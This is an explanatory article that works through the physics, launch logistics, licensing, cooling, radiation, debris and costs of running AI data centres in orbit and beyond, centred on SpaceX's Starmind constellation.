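# Moving large computing systems through space, and how the limits bound the expansion of AI beyond Earth

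## What has to be moved, and the physics that limits it

The expansion of artificial intelligence (AI) beyond Earth means running AI systems on computers in orbit, on other planets and moons, or around other stars. AI now runs almost entirely in data centres on the ground. The largest weigh thousands of tonnes, draw up to a gigawatt of electricity (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), and work as one machine only while their parts are close together. How quickly AI could spread beyond Earth depends partly on how capable it becomes, which nobody knows. It also depends a good deal on rockets, sunlight, heat and the speed of light, and readers can check claims about these with simple arithmetic.

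### Three meanings of "beyond Earth"

Destinations beyond Earth differ enormously in distance. Low Earth orbit, where most satellites fly, begins a few hundred kilometres up. The Moon is 384,000 km away, Mars never comes nearer than about 55 million km, and Neptune is 4.5 billion km away. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 40 trillion km away. Mars at its closest is about 100,000 times as far away as a satellite in low orbit, and Proxima Centauri is some 700,000 times as far away as Mars.

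Public statements often combine forecasts about different destinations. In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, was merging with his AI company xAI. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that "within 2 to 3 years" space, by which he meant Earth orbit, would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing. The same announcement, which Universe Today also quoted, went on to describe AI satellites built in factories on the Moon and sent into deep space by an electromagnetic launcher, and then humanity "exploring amongst the stars". Cheap rockets would bear directly on the orbital forecast, somewhat on the lunar one, and hardly at all on travel to the stars.

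Other work covers only one destination. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* compares the cost of a gigawatt of computing in three scenarios on Earth and three in orbit, and considers how fast computing could shift to orbit. Its conclusions do not apply to Mars.

### Inside an AI data centre

The basic part is a chip called a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs huge numbers of multiplications at once. Several GPUs share a server, and a stack of servers fills a rack, a metal cabinet a little taller than a person. NVIDIA, the main maker of these chips, sells a rack that connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors so tightly that they act as "a single, massive GPU". According to TechRadar, one such rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes use on average.

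Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat within the rack, and the chips fail if the heat stays there. Fans alone can no longer remove it. In a more recent 72-GPU rack from Lenovo, liquid flowing past the chips carries away 118 kilowatts and air takes the remaining 18. On the ground, chillers or cooling towers then pass the heat to the outside air or water.

Cables and switches join the racks into larger groups. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, the computer scientist Kees van Berkel (2026) describes two levels above the rack. A pod is a cluster of racks in which every machine can exchange data with every other at nearly the same speed, and a wider network links many pods across the site. Engineers treat the whole as one computer that fills a building. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to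 run.

So much wiring is needed mainly for training, the computation that sets an AI model's parameters. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that make up the finished model, and there are often more than a trillion of them. Training a leading model occupies hundreds of thousands of GPUs for months. The racks work on different batches of text and must keep averaging their results so that every copy of the model stays the same. Inference, which means running the trained model to get answers, is far less demanding. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks can serve a model with a trillion parameters. "AI in space" may therefore mean a few racks that answer questions or a huge machine that trains new models, and the first is much easier to put there.

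### The reference data centre

The later estimates use the same reference data centre so that they can be compared. It draws about 1 gigawatt and has 8,000 racks at 120 kilowatts each (960 megawatts in total), with about 576,000 GPUs among them. Van Berkel gives its output as roughly 10^22 operations per second. He assumes that each rack performs 5 × 10^17 operations per second, which gives 4 × 10^21 for the whole site. TechRadar reports 1,440 petaflops per rack, a peak rate for less precise arithmetic, which gives a little over 10^22. The difference matters little here because the estimates depend on mass and power.

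The mass of this one-gigawatt data centre in space depends on its specific power, which is a spacecraft's power divided by its mass. Musk's announcement set a target of 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, counting the complete satellite with its solar panels and radiators. At that target, the data centre would have a mass of 10,000 tonnes.

An estimate based on Starlink V3, the newest of SpaceX's internet satellites, gives a higher mass. Van Berkel lists the satellite at 2,000 kg with 250 square metres of solar panel. At 400 watts per square metre, which assumes that the panels convert 30 per cent of sunlight into electricity, they supply 100 kilowatts. That is 50 kilowatts per tonne, or 20,000 tonnes for the gigawatt. Less efficient panels would raise the mass. The comparison is also inexact because Starlink V3 carries antennas where a computing satellite would carry chips. The same method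 gives 33 kilowatts per tonne for the first Starlink generation and 50 for the second, so SpaceX's target is twice the best of the three.

SpaceX's design falls in between. *STARMIND*, the company's web page for its planned computing satellites, lists 70 kilowatts per ton for a satellite that averages 120 kilowatts of computing and peaks at 150. If the 70 refers to average power, satellites averaging a gigawatt of computing in total would weigh about 14,300 tonnes. If it refers to peak power, each satellite would weigh more than two tonnes and the total would be nearly 18,000.

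Keeping the total to 10,000 tonnes would require much lighter computers than those used on the ground. At that target, a 120-kilowatt satellite can weigh only 1.2 tonnes, less than the bare rack weighs on Earth. The reference data centre's racks alone would weigh 10,900 tonnes. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a 72-GPU rack that it designed with SpaceX for inference in orbit. It weighs about half a tonne, a third as much as its counterpart on the ground, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Eight thousand of them would weigh 4,000 tonnes. If each draws about 120 kilowatts, the target leaves 0.7 tonnes per satellite for panels, radiators, frame, thrusters and lasers, which is tight but not absurd. However, NVIDIA has not disclosed the power draw, and TechSpot notes that the half tonne may or may not include the radiators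 and solar arrays.

The estimates below therefore use both masses, 10,000 tonnes as SpaceX's goal and 20,000 tonnes as the heavier case. Neither includes a building. A satellite doesn't need one, but a data centre on the Moon or Mars would need foundations, shelter and probably a different power supply, so even 20,000 tonnes may be too low there.

### Moving mass: the rocket equation

Distance is a poor guide to the difficulty of a trip through space, because the obstacle is energy. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Tyranny (and Power) of Rocket Travel*, written aboard the International Space Station, points out that the station is only about as far from the ground as Houston is from Dallas. But a craft that only rises 400 km falls straight back. To stay up, it must also travel sideways at about 7.8 km per second, so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls.

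Engineers therefore measure a trip by its delta-v, the total change in speed the spacecraft must make. Reaching low Earth orbit takes 9 to 10 km per second, which covers the orbital speed of 7.8 km per second and the 1.5 to 2 km per second that the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance.

A rocket gains speed by throwing propellant backwards. The propellant it will burn later is dead weight until then, so the rocket must burn propellant in order to carry propellant, and the starting mass grows exponentially with delta-v. The Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rule, now known as the rocket equation, in 1903:

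starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(delta-v ÷ exhaust velocity)

Here e is about 2.718, the final mass is the mass left after the propellant is used up, and the exhaust velocity is the speed at which propellant leaves the engine.

Burning hydrogen with oxygen, among the best chemical combinations in use, gives an exhaust velocity of about 4.5 km per second. For a launch to low orbit with a delta-v of 9.4 km per second, dividing 9.4 by 4.5 gives 2.09, and e^2.09 is 8.1. Each tonne that reaches orbit therefore needs at least 8.1 tonnes on the launch pad, 7.1 of them propellant. The reference data centre would need at least 81,000 tonnes on the pad in the light case and about 162,000 in the heavy one, spread over many flights.

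Real rockets need more propellant because tanks and engines take up part of the final mass. Rockets drop empty stages on the way up to reduce this extra propellant, and the equation then applies to each stage in turn. The University of Wisconsin's *Propellant Requirements for a LH2/LOX Chemical Rocket* gives a figure of about 2,500 tonnes of propellant for every 100 tonnes delivered with Space Shuttle technology, compared with 710 tonnes in the ideal calculation above.

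With the same propellant, every further 4.5 km per second of speed multiplies the starting mass by another 2.7. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, or 3,000 km per second, the ratio of starting mass to final mass is a number with 290 digits. The observable universe holds only about 10^80 atoms, so no improvement in tanks or manufacturing would let a chemical rocket reach that speed.

A higher exhaust velocity reduces the mass ratio because it divides the exponent in the rocket equation. Doubling it would cut the ratio for a launch to orbit from 8.1 to 2.8. The other option is to avoid carrying propellant. The equation applies only to vehicles that carry their own, so arguments based on it alone don't apply to a sail pushed by a laser, Musk's proposed electromagnetic launcher on the Moon, or a capsule that brakes against an atmosphere. Each of these has different limits.

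### Moving signals: light delay

Data needs no propellant, but it cannot travel faster than light. The speed of light, c, is about 300,000 km per second, or 300 metres per microsecond. Van Berkel assumes a delay of one microsecond for each link in a data centre on the ground, so the distance between racks affects the design even within a single building. The table gives the one-way delay over longer distances and the number of cycles a chip completes in that time at 2 gigahertz, roughly the clock rate of a current GPU.

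| Path | Distance | One-way light delay | Chip cycles meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a large site | 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | 6,700 |
| Halfway round low Earth orbit, 550 km up | 21,700 km | 0.07 seconds | 145 million |
| Earth to Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 billion |
| Earth to Mars, nearest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 360 billion |
| Earth to Mars, farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes | 2.7 trillion |
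| Earth to Neptune | 4.5 billion km | 4.2 hours | 30 trillion |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 40 trillion km | 4.2 years | 270,000 trillion |

A question and its answer take twice as long. Switches and relay stations add to these figures, and nothing reduces them.

Engineers can raise a link's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, with more lasers, bigger telescopes or more power, but this doesn't reduce the delay. Even with a million times the bandwidth, the first bit sent to Mars would still arrive three to 22 minutes after it left. Some computations work well despite that delay. Others, including current methods of training AI, have to wait for each exchange before they continue.

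### From one data centre to a timetable

To test a claim about expansion, take the reference data centre through eight steps, in this order:

1. Fix the mass. The claim may involve 10,000 tonnes, 20,000, or something much smaller that grows after it arrives.
2. Launch it. At the 200 tonnes per flight that Musk expects of SpaceX's Starship rocket, the two reference masses need 50 and 100 flights.
3. Supply the power and shed the heat. A gigawatt comes in as sunlight or nuclear energy, and a gigawatt has to leave again, in a vacuum that offers no air or water to take it.
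4. Connect the parts, and find out whether the network can support training or only inference.
5. Carry the machine to its destination, which sets the delta-v against the length of the trip.
6. Build more from local material, and count which parts must still come from Earth.
7. Coordinate the sites, given the delays in the table.
8. Work out the growth: how long the new industry takes to double its capacity, and how many doublings the claim requires.

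Some of the numbers in these steps are more certain than others. The speed of light and the rocket equation will not change. Specific power and launch capacity depend on engineering and may improve a great deal within a decade. The time a factory on the Moon would need to double its output is close to a guess, since nobody has built one, and any forecast that depends on it is at least as uncertain.

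### Hardware, software and building on site

Moving computers, sending software to computers already at the destination, and building new computers there happen at very different speeds. The most common mistake in this subject is to treat them as one activity.

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes. A Starlink laser link, which carries up to 100 gigabits per second according to van Berkel, could send them to a neighbouring satellite in under three minutes. The roughly five racks that run the model would weigh 6 to 12 tonnes as satellites and would have to be launched by rocket. The reference data centre, which could train the model's successor, weighs more than a thousand times as much as those racks.

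An AI's weights can be sent at the speed of light, but the machine that receives and runs them, or the tools to make it, must first travel at the speed of a spacecraft. No known engine could bring 10,000 tonnes to another star in a reasonable time, but a much smaller cargo might be able to build a large data centre there. The extreme case is a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from material it finds. Building on site reduces the mass that has to be transported, but construction takes time, and the approach depends on how much of a modern chip factory can fit into the cargo.

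In practice, an expansion would combine all three, and the order matters. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of c would take about 420 years to reach Proxima Centauri. Model weights transmitted at the speed of light would take just over four years, but they would be useless unless the probe had built hardware to run them by the time they arrived.

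## Putting a data centre in orbit

Low Earth orbit is the nearest place beyond Earth where a data centre could run, and companies have begun testing the idea on a very small scale. In May 2025, the Chinese company ADA Space put 12 computing satellites into orbit. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a satellite carrying one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Starcloud later reported that the chip had run a small Google language model and trained a toy model on the works of Shakespeare. Stewart (2026), who campaigns against SpaceX's plan, cited Starcloud's launch to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio frequencies, as evidence that SpaceX's technology was not the first of its kind. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so the reference data centre would need more than a million times the power of Starcloud's chip. All claims about a gigawatt in orbit therefore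 come from calculation or from experience with communications satellites.

### Launching 10,000 tonnes

If each flight delivers 100 tonnes, the reference data centre needs 100 flights in the light case and 200 in the heavy one. Musk expects Starship to carry 200 tonnes per flight, which would halve both numbers.

Starship has so far carried much less. It first reached orbit on its fourteenth test flight, on 28 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). It released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, but one of the spacecraft's engines shut down during the ascent and SpaceX cut the mission short. The fifteenth flight, on 13 November, released another 26 from an orbit about 275 km up. Van Berkel lists each satellite at two tonnes, so each flight delivered 52 tonnes. SpaceX chose that load for two tests, and the rocket may be able to lift much more. At 52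 tonnes a flight, the light data centre would take 192 flights. Everything Starship has put in orbit so far weighs about 1 per cent as much as that data centre.

Low launch prices depend on reusing both stages of the rocket. On Flight 15, SpaceX tried for the first time to catch both the booster and the upper stage with the launch tower's mechanical arms in a single mission. The booster missed its return and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reported that the tower caught the upper stage after 22.5 hours in flight, the first time it had done so. SpaceX has not yet shown how soon or how cheaply a caught upper stage can fly again.

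Permits also limit how often Starship can launch. In *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, Canales (2026) counts about 145 launches a year that US agencies have approved or cleared across three sites. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's licence, but the count matches the agencies' environmental reviews. These allow 25 launches a year from Starbase in Texas, 44 from Launch Complex 39A at the Kennedy Space Center and 76 from Space Launch Complex 37 at Cape Canaveral.

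The 145 permitted flights would lift 14,500 tonnes a year at 100 tonnes each. If Starship carried nothing else, that would be enough for 1.45 gigawatts at SpaceX's target mass, or about 0.7 gigawatts in the heavy case. These figures would double at 200 tonnes per flight. The permits therefore allow enough flights to launch the reference data centre within a year or two of Starship reaching that pace.

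SpaceX has a far larger stated goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, that means lifting a million tonnes annually, which takes 10,000 flights of 100 tonnes, or 27 a day. This is roughly 30 times the number of orbital launches worldwide in 2025, and about 70 times the number the permits allow. SpaceX itself gives the requirement as "thousands of launches per year" in a securities filing quoted by Canales.

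SpaceX's best argument is its record with its smaller rocket, the Falcon. Van Berkel notes that the company launched 12 to 16 Falcons a month during 2025, a yearly rate of 144 to 192. That is about as often as its permits would now let it launch Starship. Regulators have also raised the limit on Starship launches at Starbase before, from five a year to 25. Reaching a few hundred Starship flights a year within a decade would continue that trend, but ten thousand a year would require new launch sites, new propellant plants and a flight schedule closer to an airline's.

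SpaceX may also lack buyers for so much computing, since its goal would exceed the whole projected market, on the ground and in orbit. Van Berkel cites a projection of worldwide data-centre investment in which the capacity added in 2030, for training and inference together, is well below 100 gigawatts.

### The Starmind licence

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 for permission to operate up to one million computing satellites. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) quoted the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". A Kardashev II civilization, named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, uses the entire energy output of its star. A million satellites using an average of 120 kilowatts each for computing would need 120 gigawatts in total, and the Sun emits about three million billion times that amount.

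The FCC granted the application on 25 November 2026. This was the first US authorisation for a constellation of data centres in space. The FCC found that the grant would let SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology that advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence" (quoted in David, 2026, *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*). It rejected petitions from Viasat, Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper Systems and the American Astronomical Society.

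An FCC licence mainly concerns radio. Starmind satellites will communicate mostly by laser, but SpaceX needs radio frequencies for backup links and emergency commands. Canales reports that the FCC expressly declined to judge whether orbital data centres make economic sense. The FCC also did not require a bond, which an operator forfeits if it misses its deadlines.

*FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines. The table adds the number of flights needed to meet them at 100 tonnes per flight, assuming each satellite weighs 1.7 to 2.1 tonnes. That range follows from SpaceX's published figure of 70 kilowatts per ton.

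| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites launched in total | Further flights needed | Flights per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 1,700–2,100 | 190–240, if launches began at once |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 6,900–8,600 | 2,300–2,900 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 8,600–10,700 | 4,300–5,400 |

SpaceX can meet the first deadline with a single satellite seven years from now. Meeting the second would take more flights than the current permits allow, even if SpaceX had started in November 2026 and used Starship for nothing else. If each flight carried 200 tonnes, SpaceX could meet the second deadline within the permitted number of flights, but not the later deadlines.

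The licence is also small compared with SpaceX's ambition to add 100 gigawatts a year. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, that would take about 830,000 new satellites a year, and SpaceX would reach the limit of one million in about 14 months. Larger satellites would make the licence last longer. The "million data centres" in news reports is the maximum number of satellites the licence allows, and SpaceX may never build most of them. Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet.

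### Collecting a gigawatt of sunlight

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces it, and van Berkel's panels turn about 400 of those into electricity. A gigawatt then needs

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 400 watts per square metre = 2.5 million square metres,

or 2.5 square kilometres, a square about 1.6 km on a side. Panels that convert 22 per cent of the sunlight instead of 30 would need about 3.4 square kilometres.

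SpaceX would divide that area among thousands of satellites, each with its own panels and roughly one rack's worth of chips. AI1, the first Starmind satellite design, would need 375 square metres of panels at its peak power of 150 kilowatts. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 m, and a strip 70 m long and a little over 5 m wide would supply the area. According to NASA, the International Space Station's original solar arrays produce 84 to 120 kilowatts, so each AI1 would match those arrays in power at about half a per cent of the station's mass.

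The solar power a satellite can collect depends on its orbit as well as its panels. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends about a third of its time in the Earth's shadow. Starmind's designers, like Google's, favour a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes near the poles and turns through the year to keep the same angle to the Sun. If the satellite crosses the equator at dawn and dusk, it follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight nearly all the time. At 600 km, the Earth's tilt still causes eclipses of up to about 20 minutes per orbit for about three months a year, so Smith's description of the sunlight as continuous is slightly overstated.

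A 120-kilowatt satellite would need 40 kilowatt-hours of batteries to run at full power through a 20-minute eclipse. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, those would weigh 200 kg, about a tenth of the satellite's mass. It could instead slow or pause its computing during the eclipse. Either way, a solar panel in such an orbit produces several times as much energy over a year as the same panel on the ground, where night, cloud and the low winter Sun reduce its output. This is the main physical advantage of orbit, and none of the critics disputes it.

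### Getting rid of a gigawatt of heat

The chips turn the whole gigawatt into heat. On the ground, air or water carries heat away from a hot surface. A satellite is in a vacuum, so it can lose heat only as infrared radiation, the invisible glow that every warm object gives off. Advocates often point out that space is cold, and Smith gives this as the reason an orbital data centre needs no water, but cold surroundings don't remove heat by themselves.

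The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the strength of that glow:

power emitted = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the emitting area, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero, which is −273 °C), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface gives off at the same temperature, about 0.9 for a good radiator coating.

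Reports on AI1 give it a radiator of 110 square metres. A flat panel emits from both faces, so the emitting area is 220 square metres. For the satellite's peak of 150 kilowatts, the law gives

T⁴ = 150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 220) = 1.34 × 10^10,

and the fourth root of that number is 340 K, or 67 °C. At the average load of 120 kilowatts, the radiator would settle at about 322 K, or 48 °C. Both temperatures lie within the range in which liquid-cooled chips work, so SpaceX's published design is consistent with physics.

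A gigawatt at peak load needs about 6,700 such satellites. Their radiators would cover 0.73 square kilometres, less than a third of the area of their solar panels. So any spacecraft that can carry enough panels to power its chips can probably carry enough radiator to cool them, contrary to the common objection that a large computer cannot be cooled in a vacuum.

Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a radiator 10 per cent hotter in kelvins emits 46 per cent more heat. The table shows the effect for a gigawatt, again assuming two faces and an emissivity of 0.9.

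| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre of panel | Panel area for 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 watts | 1.21 km² |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 1,070 watts | 0.93 km² |
| 340 K (67 °C) | 1,360 watts | 0.73 km² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 1,910 watts | 0.52 km² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 watts | 0.38 km² |

Chips that tolerate higher temperatures would therefore allow a smaller and lighter radiator. Musk has put the design temperature of GPUs at 370 K, and van Berkel uses that figure. The radiator has to be cooler than the chips, because the temperature drops a few degrees at every joint, pipe and plate between them. Hot chips also leak more current and fail sooner, so designers have to weigh the mass they save on the radiator against the chips they lose.

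The calculation so far leaves out heat from outside. The Earth emits an average of about 240 watts of infrared radiation per square metre, and about 200 of those reach each square metre of a surface facing the ground at an altitude of 600 km. If one face of AI1's radiator pointed down, it would absorb about 20 kilowatts. The radiator would then warm from 340 K to about 351 K, or the designers would have to make it 15 per cent larger to keep it at 340 K.

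Direct sunlight is much worse, because a dark radiator facing the Sun would absorb about 1,225 watts per square metre, nearly as much as it emits at 340 K. Operators therefore keep the radiator edge-on to the Sun or behind the solar panels, and coat it with a white material that reflects sunlight but still emits infrared. These coatings darken over the years, so a radiator needs spare area at launch.

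Van Berkel checked the simpler version of his calculation, which assumes no absorbed heat and perfect emission, against the Starlink V2 Mini, a satellite already in orbit. It has about 40 kilowatts of solar panels, so at 370 K it should need 19 square metres of two-sided radiator. Photographs suggest that its radiators are two to three times smaller. Van Berkel suggests that the panels may convert less than 30 per cent of the sunlight, that some of the power may go into batteries by day, and that a patterned structure of fins may increase the radiating area. Starlink is therefore weak evidence that a satellite can be cooled at a full 100 kilowatts, although van Berkel considers it plausible that conduction alone, without pumps, would be enough.

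Mass is a harder problem than area. At SpaceX's target, a 120-kilowatt satellite with a rack like Kyber Galaxy has only 0.7 tonnes left for 300 square metres of panel and 110 square metres of radiator. That is 1.7 kg per square metre, before allowing for the frame, thrusters or lasers. A plain aluminium sheet one millimetre thick is heavier, at 2.7 kg per square metre. AI1's published figures leave about 3 kg per square metre, which is still very light for a radiator with coolant in it.

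### Radiation

Outside the atmosphere, fast protons and other charged particles pass through the electronics and damage them over years. Engineers measure this cumulative damage as a total dose, in rads. A single particle can also flip a bit in memory or during a calculation, which corrupts the result without breaking the chip.

Satellite builders traditionally buy radiation-hardened chips, and Starlink satellites carry some. They are expensive, slower than ordinary chips and several manufacturing generations behind them, so van Berkel rules them out for AI. The alternative is to fly commercial chips behind shielding and accept some errors.

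Google's researchers tested that approach for Project Suncatcher, a proposal for close formations of satellites carrying AI chips. They put a Tensor Processing Unit, one of Google's AI processors, in a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons to imitate the particles in a sun-synchronous orbit. They expected a chip shielded by the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminium to receive about 150 rads a year in that orbit, or 750 over a five-year mission. In their 2025 paper, they reported that the most sensitive part, the memory stacked beside the processor, began to show irregularities only after about 2,000 rads. One chip took 15,000 rads without a permanent failure from the accumulated dose.

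These results remove one supposed obstacle, with a margin of nearly three for the most sensitive part. However, the tests exposed only chips to the beam, not complete satellites with power converters, pumps and lasers. Google also assumed an orbit at about 650 km. The FCC has licensed Starmind for altitudes from 500 to 1,002 km, and the proton dose rises steeply towards the top of that range.

Shielding also adds mass. Aluminium 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square metre, so a box of it around a standard rack would weigh about 240 kg, nearly half as much as Kyber Galaxy. Designers can save some of that mass by shielding only the sensitive chips and by placing tanks and structure where they block the particles.

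Memory with error-correcting codes can repair a flipped bit using extra bits it stores, and software can detect a bad result and repeat the step. An undetected error during inference usually spoils one answer, but in a long training run it can spread to every copy of the model, so training needs more checks.

### Failed parts and replacement

Musk described the satellites as having "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". Technicians won't visit them, but parts will still fail. Meta's report on its Llama 3 model (2024) gives an idea of how often. During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and traced 58.7 per cent of them to the GPUs or their memory. At that rate, about one GPU in ten would cause an interruption each year, or around 160 interruptions a day in the reference data centre.

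Many of these faults clear after a restart. If one doesn't, a technician on the ground can replace the part, but in orbit the operator can only switch off the faulty chip and keep using the rest. If every fault were permanent, 59 per cent of the GPUs would still work after five years. Because many faults are temporary, the true figure should be much higher. However, a failed pump or power converter could also disable 72 healthy GPUs at once. Spare chips, duplicate pumps and careful testing before launch all help, but the spare chips and pumps add mass.

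According to Van Berkel, low-orbit satellites last about five years. Supporters reply that owners want to replace AI chips after about that long anyway, because newer ones do far more work with the same power. The argument is sound for the chips, but an operator on the ground keeps the building, transformers and cooling plant and installs new racks, while in orbit the panels, radiators and thrusters burn up with the old chips.

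Replacing worn-out satellites limits the size of a fleet more tightly than the first launch does. Keeping the reference data centre running takes 2,000 tonnes of new satellites a year in the light case and 4,000 in the heavy one. If SpaceX used all 145 permitted flights at 100 tonnes each, it could sustain about seven gigawatts, or less than four with heavier satellites. At that size, every flight would carry replacements. Launching a hundred gigawatts a year, with the same five-year life, would lead to a standing fleet of 500 gigawatts and some four million satellites.

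### Debris, re-entry and the night sky

A retired satellite has to come down or move out of the way. In its application, SpaceX proposes to send some into the atmosphere and park others in higher orbits or in orbits around the Sun, according to Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC Filings Outline Orbital AI Data Centers Built on Optical Mesh*. The company expects more than 99 per cent of these disposals to succeed. It would also move a satellite whenever the calculated chance of a collision exceeds one in 100,000.

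Keeping 99 per cent of satellites under control would be an excellent record for a constellation of ordinary size, but in a constellation of a million it would leave 10,000 uncontrolled, about as many satellites as Starlink has in orbit today. Each five-year replacement cycle could add another 10,000.

How long a dead satellite stays in orbit depends on its altitude, because thin air still reaches a few hundred kilometres up and slows whatever passes through it. NASA's rule of thumb is that debris below 600 km falls back within several years. At 800 km it stays up for centuries, and above 1,000 km for a thousand years or more, so a satellite that fails near the top of Starmind's range is practically permanent. If two dead satellites collided there, they would leave thousands of fragments, which could destroy other satellites in turn, a chain reaction that engineers call the Kessler syndrome.

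According to Canales, the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km and put off deciding whether the company may leave dead satellites in high orbits or around the Sun. SpaceX plans to put nearly all of its satellites above 600 km, so most of the million licensed satellites still lack an approved debris plan.

Satellites that do come down leave dust in the atmosphere, because they consist largely of aluminium, which burns on re-entry into fine particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel describes a simulation by scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, who assumed that 10,000 tonnes a year would re-enter. With re-entries over the equator, the dust gathered 10 to 30 km up, at latitudes beyond 30 degrees north and south. It changed temperatures by up to 1.5 °C in the mesosphere, a layer of thin air above the stratosphere, and weakened the springtime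 ozone hole.

Van Berkel counts the ozone layer among the things at risk, even though the simulation showed a reduced ozone hole. The simulation dealt with how the dust accumulates and how it absorbs and emits radiation, but chemists also worry about reactions on the surface of the particles. With a five-year life, the reference data centre would add 2,000 to 4,000 tonnes a year, less than half of the simulated amount. The complete Starmind constellation would add 340,000 to 430,000 tonnes a year, and launching a million tonnes every year would eventually mean a million tonnes returning every year. Multiplying the simulated effects by 40 or 100 would not give a reliable forecast for these cases, because the atmosphere may respond quite differently at that scale. The FCC did not examine the question, which it considers outside its jurisdiction.

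The FCC took the same view of astronomy. Smith reports that the American Astronomical Society was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision. Each satellite would reflect sunlight and radiate about 100 kilowatts of waste heat in the infrared. The LOFAR telescope, a network of antennas centred in the Netherlands, has already detected radio noise leaking from Starlink satellites. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked the FCC to assess the combined effect of all the planned constellations. It lists nine companies with such plans, five of them American. None of these problems would prevent a gigawatt of computing from working in orbit, but they could lead governments to cap the number of satellites long before rocket or factory capacity limits it.

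### The cost compared with the ground

Launch costs have fallen faster than any other cost of putting a data centre in orbit. Reusing the first stage of the Falcon rocket cut the price per kilogram to about a tenth of the earlier trend. Van Berkel expects Starship to lower it to $200 per kilogram. At that price, launching the light data centre would cost $2 billion and the heavy one $4 billion. A ground site of the same power costs $35–60 billion to build.

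Google's Suncatcher paper uses the same threshold of $200 per kilogram. It projects that launch prices could fall to that level by the mid-2030s, and that the yearly cost of launching a satellite, per kilowatt of power, would then roughly equal the yearly cost of electricity per kilowatt for a data centre on the ground. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so it doesn't establish that orbital computing would break even at that price, as is often claimed.

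For that comparison, the table divides the reference data centre's launch cost by all the electricity its satellites use in five years. Starcloud's figures for launch costs have ranged from $30 per kilogram to the $500 its chief executive cited in March, according to Canales's newsletter, Satellite Insights.

| Launch price per kg | Launch bill, 10,000 tonnes | Per kilowatt-hour | Launch bill, 20,000 tonnes | Per kilowatt-hour |
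|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $0.3 billion | 0.7 cents | $0.6 billion | 1.4 cents |
| $200 | $2 billion | 4.6 cents | $4 billion | 9.1 cents |
| $500 | $5 billion | 11.4 cents | $10 billion | 22.8 cents |

Van Berkel puts the energy bill of a one-gigawatt site on the ground at $0.6 billion a year, or 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $200 per kilogram, launch costs less than this energy bill in the light case and more in the heavy one, so the mass of the satellites matters as much as the launch price.

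Van Berkel's breakdown of construction costs gives supporters a stronger case. On the ground, electrical equipment costs $14–18 billion, cooling $5–10 billion, land and buildings $7–12 billion, and water and other utilities up to $1 billion. An orbital data centre needs none of these in their usual form, and its sunlight is free. Launching it costs $2–4 billion and avoids $26–41 billion of construction.

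The satellites that replace all this equipment last about five years, while a building and its electrical plant can last perhaps 20. Over 20 years, the ground site would cost that initial $26–41 billion plus $18 billion in running costs, or $44–59 billion without the chips. The orbital version would need four generations of satellites, each launched at $200 per kilogram. It would break even with the ground site only if each generation, again without chips, cost less than about $900–1,300 per kilogram to build in the light case or $350–550 in the heavy one. Conventional communications satellites cost tens of thousands of dollars per kilogram. Mass production has made Starlink far cheaper than that, but SpaceX would have to keep cutting costs while also making its satellites lighter.

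This estimate ignores interest, insurance, ground stations and failed launches, most of which would make orbit less competitive. Its starting assumptions may also favour orbit. Van Berkel assigns only 35–40 per cent of construction cost to computing hardware, while the Epoch AI analysis he draws on attributes 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership to servers. Chips cost at least as much in orbit as on the ground, so the larger their share of the total, the smaller the possible saving from free sunlight.

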